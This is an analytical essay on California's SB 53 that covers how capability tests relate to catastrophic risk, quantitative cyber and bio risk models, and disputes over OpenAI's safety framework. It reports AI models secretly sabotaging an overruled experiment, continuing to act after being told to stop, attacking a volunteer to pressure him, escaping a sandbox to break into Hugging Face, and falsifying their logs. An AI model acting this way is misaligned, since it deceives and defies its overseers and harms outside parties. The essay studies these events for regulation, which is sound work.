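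Real incidents are harder to dismiss. The maintainer in AISI's July test was a real person, and the systems that Claude models entered in Anthropic's four incidents belonged to real organisations. Lynch and colleagues also mention a case that nobody had set up as a test, in which an autonomous agent published a personal attack on a volunteer to try to change his mind after he rejected its code. Yet such events appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own testing and training and found no other case as severe as its four, though most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such behaviour.

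Even a contrived test can therefore help make a kind of crime foreseeable. But whether the risk is also material depends on how often similar situations arise in real use, which can't be inferred from how often the crime occurs in a specially chosen scenario.

### What it means to lose control

The remaining way a model can create catastrophic risk under SB 53 is by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but the act doesn't define control. It could mean the ability to stop a model, to keep it inside certain systems, to know what it is doing, or to make it follow instructions. The definition of a critical safety incident doesn't settle this, because it refers both to "loss of control" and to subverting a developer's "controls or monitoring".

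The July test would count as a loss of control under only some of these meanings. AISI could still contain and stop its agents. None tried to break out of the isolated environment, and AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. But AISI hadn't authorised what the agents were doing, and it didn't notice until three days after they began acting outside the task on 25 July. The agent that broke into Hugging Face the same month had first escaped its testing environment, and that escape would count as a loss of control under almost any definition.

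Different tests address different meanings of control. Autonomy tests measure whether a model has the skills to pursue a long task without people. Replication tests measure whether it can copy itself to other computers and run there, which could make it harder to stop. Song and Qi cite research in which 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate themselves. The replication and AI-research tasks in AISI's report are simplified versions of the real activities, so success in them may not carry over to well-protected computers. A model that copies itself at a tester's request has shown an ability that would matter if it later tried to evade control, but it hasn't evaded anyone's control by doing so.

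Sabotage tests come closer to measuring propensity. Lynch and colleagues simulated an AI laboratory in which a model had objected to an experiment and its manager had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 runs, and ten other models never did so in a combined 200 runs. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or changed the work openly, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs. Open interference evades control if control means obedience, but the laboratory still had control if the term means being able to see what the model has done and reverse it.

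The words "developer or user" add another difficulty, because the two may want different things. A model that refuses to help a user commit fraud disobeys the user but follows its developer's rules, and it would be odd to call that an escape from control. In one run of the fraud scenario, the founder told GPT-5.5 to stop taking actions, but it later used his laptop to warn the investors. The warning may have been morally justified, but it defied both the founder and OpenAI, whose published rules for its models forbid it. A developer could define evasion as continuing to act after an authorised person has ordered the model to stop, which would cover the warning but not the refusal. It could then test for evasion by giving that order in the middle of a task and recording what the model does next.

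## From test scores to the likelihood and size of harm

To relate a test score to SB 53's thresholds for casualties and dollar damage, analysts estimate how many people attempt an attack each year, how likely they are to succeed at each stage, and how often a successful attack exceeds a threshold. They then estimate how the AI model changes each number. For a crime by an AI acting alone, they replace the number of attempts with the number of tasks in which the AI could misbehave.

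The approach comes from older industries. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1975 American study of nuclear reactors, which broke a possible disaster into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. The paper also points out that SB 53 and the EU's AI Act leave the method for assessing AI risks largely undefined.

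### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose people attempt a certain kind of attack twice a year, and each attempt has four stages. For attackers who reach each stage, the chances of getting through it are 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. An attempt succeeds only if the attacker gets through all four, so the chance of success is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

One successful attack in ten causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The expected number of attacks that exceed the legal threshold is therefore 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years on average.

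A trial then shows that a model raises the chance of success at the third stage from 0.4 to 1.0. The share of attempts that succeed rises to 2.5%, and the expected number of attacks above the legal figure rises to 0.005 a year, or one every 200 years.

Now suppose the fourth stage is harder, with a 0.001 chance of success instead of 0.1. The trial would have the same result, because it tested only the third stage, but the risk would be a hundredth as large.

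| | Fourth stage succeeds 1 time in 10 | Fourth stage succeeds 1 time in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Successful attempts, without and with the model** | 1% and 2.5% | 0.01% and 0.025% |
| **Yearly attacks above 50 casualties, without the model** | 0.002 | 0.00002 |
| **Yearly attacks above 50 casualties, with the model** | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| **Attacks the model adds each year** | 0.003 | 0.00003 |
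| **Relative increase** | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

In both columns, 60% of the successful attacks would not have succeeded without the model, so it may well "materially contribute" to them. Whether the risk is "material" depends on the absolute numbers, which differ by a factor of 100. A model could therefore contribute materially to attacks that are too unlikely to count as a material risk.

The model might also change the other factors. If it made the attack look easier, people might try four times a year instead of twice. If it also improved their planning, 15% of successes might pass 50 casualties instead of 10%. The yearly figure in the first column would then be 4 × 0.025 × 0.15 = 0.015, three times as high, and a trial of laboratory skills would not detect either change.

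Analysts need to know what share of attacks would exceed the legal figure, because an average can mislead. If nine attacks hurt five people each and a tenth hurts 500, the tenth counts under SB 53, which requires more than 50. Ten attacks that hurt 50 people each would do almost as much harm in total, but none of them would count. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases, warns that it is hard to multiply probability by severity when an AI has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity seems infinite. SB 53's fixed figure avoids this problem, since the analyst only has to estimate the chance of exceeding it, but it treats an attack that hurts 60 people the same as one that hurts 60 million.

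The trial result itself may be too low. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do.

### Models of cyberattack losses

The most detailed public attempt to do this with real data is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report led by the research organisation SaferAI. It models nine cyberattack scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage from each success. It uses incident data and expert review to set a baseline without useful AI.

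To add the effect of AI, the researchers asked nine cybersecurity experts how each factor in one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, would change if attackers had a model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons and revised their answers. This scenario alone took up to 50 estimates per expert, so the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other scenarios.

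The estimates were combined by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values and records the result, which produces a range for the total risk. This is better than multiplying the highest guesses together, because the factors are unlikely to all be at their highest at once.

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI available in late 2025 increased the expected losses. Expected losses fell in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, but this may be mainly because the simulated experts often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline had. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the human experts predicted far larger increases than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The human experts weren't always consistent either. One seems to have ignored the baseline, giving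 a figure for attackers with AI that was only a third of the figure without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Their comparison of the four factors may be more useful. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios, so a developer that tests only whether attacks succeed could miss a rise in the number of attackers or in the damage per attack.

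The model estimates expected loss per year, but SB 53 covers harm from a single incident. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, apply a similar method to newer AI models and acknowledge this mismatch. On their central assumptions, public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $67.9 billion a year in cyber losses. But about 73% of this comes from phishing, simple malware and similar attacks, which cause many small losses rather than one huge one. The paper therefore uses SB 53's $1 billion figure only as a rough reference point and doesn't claim that any one attack would reach it.

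Their figure is also very uncertain. It depends on an estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and they chose most of the other values themselves. It also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. If defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added losses from the simpler attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

The calculation does give safeguards a target. Restrictions on access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added losses below $1 billion a year. An auditor could then investigate whether customer checks and monitoring achieve anything close to that reduction. But a regulator applying SB 53 would need a separate estimate of the chance of one enormous attack.

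### Forecasts of epidemics

There is much less data on biological weapons, and analysts rely more on judgement. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, starts from a hypothetical trial in which a model raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. The model also helps people write attack plans that an expert panel considers satisfactory. Righetti estimates that about 1% could make such a virus without the model, so a trial would need roughly 85 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. That is only slightly more than Active Site had in its laboratory trial.

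Righetti's model has six parameters: the number of people with each level of training, the share who could make the virus, the share the authorities would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack would start an epidemic, and the number of deaths. In the hypothetical case, the number of people able to carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only about sevenfold, from 0.15% to 1.0%. One reason is that Righetti thinks biologists with laboratory PhDs, many of whom already have the skills, are more likely to try than the graduates the AI would newly enable.

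The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a larger group, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters, about the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 (Williams, Righetti et al., 2025, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*). A later survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams et al.), asked 77 people to predict the result of Active Site's trial and to estimate how such results would affect the risk of an outbreak. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology.

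| Forecast | Harm | What the AI can do | Median yearly risk, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Righetti** | Epidemic started by one person or a very small group | Helps 10% more science graduates make influenza, and helps plan attacks | 0.15% and 1.0% |
| **Eleven reviewers of Righetti's model** | The same | The same | 0.1% and 0.6% |
| **Williams and colleagues, experts** | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | Matches a top team of virologists on the VCT | 0.3% and 1.5% |
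| **Parry and colleagues** | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | Raises novices' success in a laboratory trial from 5% to 25% | 0.3% and 0.7% |

The medians are fairly close despite wide disagreement. Righetti's 90% range for the higher figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. In the later survey, the middle half of the first forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

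The virology result also shows how hard it is to attach a risk to a test score. Most experts in the 2025 survey thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts implied that the risk for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5%, but the median in the later survey began at only 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people, so these figures don't contradict each other. Experts who imagined an AI that could pass the test may also have pictured one from the 2030s that was more capable in many other ways.

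The median forecast for Active Site's trial was that 27% of novices with AI models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%, which suggests that expertise in virology doesn't guarantee good estimates of what novices can do. Superforecasters came closest, with 16%. After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which is a sensible response to one null result with old models.

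A fivefold uplift in the laboratory raised the forecast risk only from 0.3% to 0.7%, whereas in the worked example a fivefold improvement at one stage would raise the risk fivefold. The forecasters' smaller increase makes sense because their definition includes laboratory accidents, and because trained scientists don't need the help a novice would. If about a third of the risk depended on novices' skills, that part would rise from 0.1% to 0.5% while the other 0.2% stayed the same, for a total of 0.7%.

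None of these forecasts matches SB 53. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is 2,000 times the act's casualty figure, and an attack that hurts 60 people is presumably much more likely. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths a year at about $100 billion, but that can't be compared with the act's dollar figure, which covers only property.

Anterola and colleagues decided not to give a figure for biological risk because, in their view, the yearly number of sophisticated attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed the whole sequence succeed, and the casualties are hypothetical. There are therefore no data to correct a wrong estimate, as there eventually will be for cyber losses. They also found no agreed tests for the last stages, preparing and delivering the weapon. In the worked example, the untested fourth stage determines whether the risk is 0.005 or 0.00005.

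They add that such a stage may be less of an obstacle than it looks, because attackers may have several ways through it. If two independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, which nearly doubles the risk.

### Linked stages and unimagined events

Simple multiplication also goes wrong if a model changes who reaches the later stages. Suppose that 20% of the attackers in the worked example are skilled and the rest are not, and that both groups do equally well in the first two stages. Without the model, skilled attackers get through the third stage 80% of the time and unskilled ones 30% of the time, which gives the original average of 40%. At the fourth stage, skilled attackers succeed a quarter of the time and unskilled ones never do. The overall success rate is still 1%:

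0.5 × 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.3 × 0) = 0.01.

With the model, everyone gets through the third stage, but most of the extra people who get through are unskilled and fail at the fourth. The success rate becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 × 0.25, or 1.25%. The risk rises by a quarter, not by a factor of 2.5, even though the trial result and the original stage averages have not changed.

Analysts can represent this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the ones that depend on it. Here, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to the third and fourth stages. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result or an incident, analysts update the relevant probability and the change carries through the network. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these networks to set limits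 on cyber risk and illustrates the method with AI-assisted phishing, but it doesn't propose a single limit. SaferAI's cyber models also use Bayesian networks, but in a simplified form that analysts can't use to answer every question about how one stage affects another.

However, each arrow requires more estimates. A yes-or-no event that depends on four other yes-or-no events needs 2⁴, or 16, probabilities, and experts may have no evidence for most of them.

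No network can include an event that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their likelihood and cost. The groups would repeat the process, gradually identifying events that nobody had imagined before. Separating the groups matters because people who have just written a vivid story may find it too plausible. Underwriters could also reduce exaggerated fears by finding that a detailed scenario is very unlikely.

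The precedent is American terrorism insurance. In 2024, a federal programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical radiological bomb in Atlanta, specifying the street corner and wind direction. The published request shows that insurers can estimate the cost of an attack that has never happened. But the part Carpenter and colleagues quote covers only losses, so it is better evidence that underwriters can estimate a catastrophe's size than its probability.

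### Guesswork and false precision

Critics can fairly object that these numbers are guesses multiplied by other guesses, often based on thin research. In 2024, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* found that existing research on AI and biological risk was at an early stage and often speculative. A figure such as 1.0% looks like a measurement, and people who repeat it tend to leave out the range. A company could also make the estimate almost as low as it wanted by choosing a low enough value for a stage that nobody can test.

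Supporters reply that experts' estimates have helped regulators elsewhere. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier pilot of SaferAI's approach, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear plants. The comparison is limited because engineers know a reactor's parts and can list most of the ways it might fail, while attackers change their methods and general-purpose AI has far more uses than a reactor.

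A better reply is that a bare capability threshold depends on the same guesses. Adding safeguards when a model doubles novices' success at a laboratory task makes sense only if enough people would attempt an attack and its later stages wouldn't stop nearly all of them. A written risk model lets a critic find these assumptions and challenge them. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a forecast of a tenfold rise in damage is much easier to disprove than a claim that damage will rise "significantly".

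Rough numbers can be good enough for some decisions. Suppose three factors in the worked example could each be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent and each range covers the true value 90% of the time, the combined range is a factor of about 6.7 either way, so the yearly figure of 0.005 could be anywhere from about 0.0007 to 0.03. A regulator worried about anything above 0.0002 could act without knowing the exact value. But if the value for the fourth stage could be anywhere between 0.1 and 0.001, the calculation wouldn't be enough to decide, and research on that stage would be more useful than another trial of the third.

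Numerical estimates are therefore easiest to justify when analysts use them to compare safeguards or decide what to test next. For cyberattacks, incident data can also put some limits on estimates of total risk. For biological weapons, the absolute figures mostly reflect what experts believe, so a developer would have a weak argument if it relied on one to dismiss a worrying trial result.

### How likely is a "material" risk?

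SB 53 sets no probability threshold for a "foreseeable and material" risk. Foreseeability isn't quite the same as probability, since a developer can foresee a one-in-a-million event and overlook a likely one. But a written probability estimate, like a written threat scenario, makes it easier to prove that a risk was foreseeable, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to discourage developers from making one.

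To interpret "material", a court might borrow from American securities law, which weighs the probability of an uncertain event against its magnitude. A 0.1% chance of an attack that hurts 60 people might then be immaterial, while the same chance of a pandemic would be material. The act's casualty figure would set the minimum size of the harm, and the required probability would fall as the harm grew.

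Safety regulators in other industries set explicit limits on how often severe accidents or failures may occur. American aviation rules, as Murray and colleagues describe them, require failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has a limit closer to SB 53's wording. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, treats the risk of a single industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if such an accident is expected more than once in 5,000 years.

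In the first version of the worked example, the model adds 0.003 attacks a year, 15 times the British limit. In the second, it adds 0.00003, about a seventh of the limit. The comparison is loose because the British figure concerns deaths from accidents at one industrial site, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries and covers deliberate attacks anywhere.

A risk can be material without being intolerable. British companies must reduce even risks that are below the limit, as far as is reasonably practicable. SB 53 mainly requires developers to assess, manage and disclose catastrophic risk, and it would make sense for those duties to begin well before a risk becomes intolerable. One in 5,000 a year is therefore probably too high a threshold for "material", though a court could disagree.

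Any numerical limit would also need a unit. Flight hours suit aviation because the danger grows with the time spent flying. If a model handled a billion conversations a day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow one every day. A yearly limit makes more sense, but the total risk still depends on how many years are counted. A risk of 0.5% a year adds up to about 1.5% over three years, and a model that anyone can download has no clear end date because copies can stay in use indefinitely. Responsibility is also difficult to divide, since five companies with interchangeable models could each claim responsibility for only a fifth of the risk.

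Developers don't have to wait for a court to resolve this. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, under risk-management standards, organizations choose their criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before the analysis. A company could state in its frontier AI framework what yearly probability it treats as material, for which harm and over what period. Outsiders could then at least check that it had chosen the number before it saw the test results.

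## Declaring, reporting and disputing a crossed threshold

Under SB 53, the developer decides whether its model has reached a capability threshold, and no official has to agree. OpenAI describes its procedure in the Preparedness Framework. Staff run automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that the company chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have a dangerous capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders. It can conclude that the model has crossed the capability threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for more evidence, such as a laboratory trial. The group then recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject. A committee of the board oversees the process.

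Test scores alone don't determine whether a threshold has been crossed, because the framework also calls for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is reasonable, since a test may be faulty, but it makes a breach hard to prove. A regulator with a worrying score would still have to show that the company's overall judgement was wrong.

Commercial pressure pushes companies towards judging that a model is below the threshold. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as recalling "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

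### What the developer must publish

A large developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, lists what the report has to summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the developer carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
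- how far outside evaluators took part
- any other steps the developer took to follow the framework.

A system card can serve as the report. The developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The developer does not have to publish a report for a model that only its own staff use.

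A developer could probably meet these requirements without publishing any scores, cut-offs or sample sizes. A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

It can also be unclear when a new report is due, because each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model,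 in which case the public used a new frontier model for seven days before its report appeared.

SB 53 also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the prohibition extends to statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The act exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely announced that a model was safe without looking at the test results would probably fail the reasonableness condition.

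This exemption covers only statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different part of the act and has no good-faith exception. A company that misunderstood its own framework might therefore have a defence for telling the public it had complied, but not for failing to comply.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

The first prominent dispute over these rules began on 5 February 2026, when OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but couldn't rule it out.

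OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out that caution and called the model the company's first that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026). His remark is unlikely to count as a misleading statement, because it overstated the danger rather than hiding it and the system card gave the accurate version.

The rating depended on three tests. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on a set of hacking challenges, and solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from eight. It scored 90%, up from 87%, on the third test, which measures how consistently a model can exploit flaws in web applications. OpenAI had kept the predecessor below High because it wasn't consistent enough. But the third test had 34 challenges, each run three times, so the gap between the two models is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance.

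GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's cut-offs on all three tests, but the company considers this "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. The simulated networks, for instance, lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. OpenAI still treated the model as High, which was a sensible precaution because waiting for proof would have meant releasing it with weaker safeguards.

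Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety commitments, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by lacking safeguards that its precautionary High rating required. OpenAI had added protections against malicious users, but the dispute was about protections in case the model itself deceived the company or sabotaged its work.

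OpenAI replied that its framework requires these protections only when a model combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Four passages in the framework are relevant to this claim.

| Passage in the framework | Reading that supports the Midas Project | Reading that supports OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
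| **Safeguards for High cyber capability:** protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The passage doesn't mention autonomy, so every High model needs them | They address the risks described beside them, which include autonomy |
| **Risks of High cyber capability:** "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model could undermine OpenAI's ability to control other risks | This explains one danger but doesn't limit the safeguards | The danger requires both abilities, so the safeguards do too |
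| **Response to long-range autonomy:** a misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any category | Every High model needs a report | The entry concerns only models that have long-range autonomy |
| **Arguments that a safeguards report can make:** "Lack of Autonomous Capability" | A company that thinks its model lacks autonomy must make that case in the report | The argument is useful when a model's autonomy is in doubt |

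The Midas Project's reading seems stronger, mainly because of the first and last rows. If a lack of autonomy removed the need for a report, it would be odd to list it among the arguments the report can make. But OpenAI's reading isn't absurd, and the requirement was already in doubt before the dispute. An outside summary from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, said that High cyber capability "probably" triggered misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

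OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that the wording was ambiguous and promised to make it more explicit. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find it ambiguous. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but it is uncertain whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If OpenAI's note was a material change rather than a clarification, the company had to publish a revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

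On OpenAI's reading, the next question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. The company had no robust test or cut-off for this, so it relied on proxies and the judgement of its own experts. The system card gives TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, as an example but reports no score for it.

Other evidence in the card is mixed. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI described the model's performance in the simulated networks as a sign of improved "long-horizon autonomy". But the security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of the long, multi-stage attacks in CyScenarioBench. In Irregular's other tests, the model often gave up or asked for hints, and the testers had to restart it.

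OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it couldn't rule this out, but it assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it couldn't measure autonomy reliably. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cyber capability, its own reading of the framework would have required the disputed safeguards.

In the system card, OpenAI came close to conceding that those safeguards were not in place. It was monitoring its employees' use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this wouldn't be adequate for a safeguards report on internal use. Its best defence was therefore that no such report was required.

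The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher notes that no independent body can settle a disagreement like this before a model ships. OpenAI could also have argued, though it apparently didn't, that a precautionary rating is not a finding that the model is High, so none of the safeguards for High were mandatory. If that argument worked, companies could apply a precautionary rating and then choose which safeguards to adopt. If it failed, a cautious company would take on legal duties that a less careful competitor could avoid by claiming to see no danger.

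### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

In July, OpenAI revealed that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had broken into Hugging Face's servers during an internal test of their hacking ability. Independent investigators from METR and Redwood Research later found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

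The table below applies SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the publicly known facts. An incident qualifies if it meets any one of the definition's four branches, but the fourth has several conditions that must all hold. The facts come from Mission Local, Constantin, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis by the Institute for Law and AI.

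| Part of the definition | What is known | Satisfied? |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals model weights, and this causes death or injury** | Nobody was hurt | No |
| **2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised** | Financial harm was limited | No |
| **3. Loss of control that causes death or injury** | The models left their test environment, but nobody was hurt | No |
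| **4. A model deceives its developer** | Agents falsified parts of their own activity logs | Probably |
| **... to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring** | The models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't monitoring the model that escaped | Arguable |
| **... outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour** | The test measured hacking ability, not deception | Probably |
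| **... in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk** | The models carried out a cyberattack without human direction, but with limited damage | Disputed |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena were less certain. They found that the first three branches clearly didn't apply, but the fourth might. Its last condition seemed hardest to satisfy, because almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the risk to some extent, and this intrusion fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage.

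Their article and Snow's statement both came before the investigators' report in late August. In July, Arnold and Llerena pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The falsified logs considerably strengthen the case for deception, though they don't resolve the question of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it had nothing to report, but the state's answer now looks less obvious than it did at the hearing.

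KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* made the definition look even narrower than it is by describing the act as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion appears only in the fourth branch and covers only tests designed to elicit deception. The third branch would still apply if a model escaped during any kind of test and injured someone.

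That branch has no minimum level of injury. A developer that lost control of a model would have to file a report if one person broke a wrist as a result, but not necessarily if hundreds of agents hacked another company. Arnold and Llerena also object that a developer may have to investigate before it knows whether the fourth branch applies, although reports are meant to bring such facts to light. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws wouldn't clearly have covered the incident either.

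Even a mandatory report would have contained little. The state's form has to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. The report would also have been exempt from public-records requests, so the public learned more from OpenAI's voluntary announcement than it would have from the filing. In their November report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

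State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. The bill's text gives good support for his claim but doesn't settle it. The final version would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including through a model acting on its own without a user's request or through a critical failure of controls. The duty to report did not depend on anyone being hurt. But OpenAI could have disputed whether the intrusion "demonstrably" increased the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage, much as it could dispute the last condition of SB 53's fourth branch.

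### The argument over OpenAI's Critical level

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that four days after OpenAI's announcement, several experts argued that the models involved had reached the company's Critical cyber level. Their claim mattered because OpenAI's framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

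Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the definition covered the intrusion. But he acknowledged that this could be disputed, because one version of the test requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels". A model that found one or two flaws, however serious, might not qualify. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical.

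The February dispute also came up again. Johnston argued that because the models had reportedly operated independently for days, OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of long-range autonomy to explain why it didn't need misalignment safeguards. This is a strong point about the models in the intrusion, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

Astra, which OpenAI later rated Critical, was not involved in the intrusion. In its first announcement about Astra, in August, OpenAI also said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating in September, it called Astra the first model it had placed at the Critical level, so it had apparently not given that rating to the unreleased model that helped attack Hugging Face.

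In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that rating. In August, it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, but it stopped short of a complete halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused some of its work with Astra, stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI can argue that the framework required a halt only until it had specified stronger safeguards, and that it had now done so. Outsiders could judge this more easily if the framework had stated beforehand what a Critical standard involved.

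OpenAI also said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. The company announced a revision on 18 August but released Astra under the existing cyber threshold. This probably wasn't a breach, because OpenAI hadn't promised to make the update first. Constantin adds that in July OpenAI had dissolved the preparedness team behind the framework.

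Three days after announcing the revision, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers would have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI had lobbied against the original bill. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the head of an AI company who thought the costs might protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the safeguards might be necessary anyway.

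California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack and was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of September (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*). The lawsuit that followed in November relies on older laws, so the court may never have to decide what the framework required or whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident.

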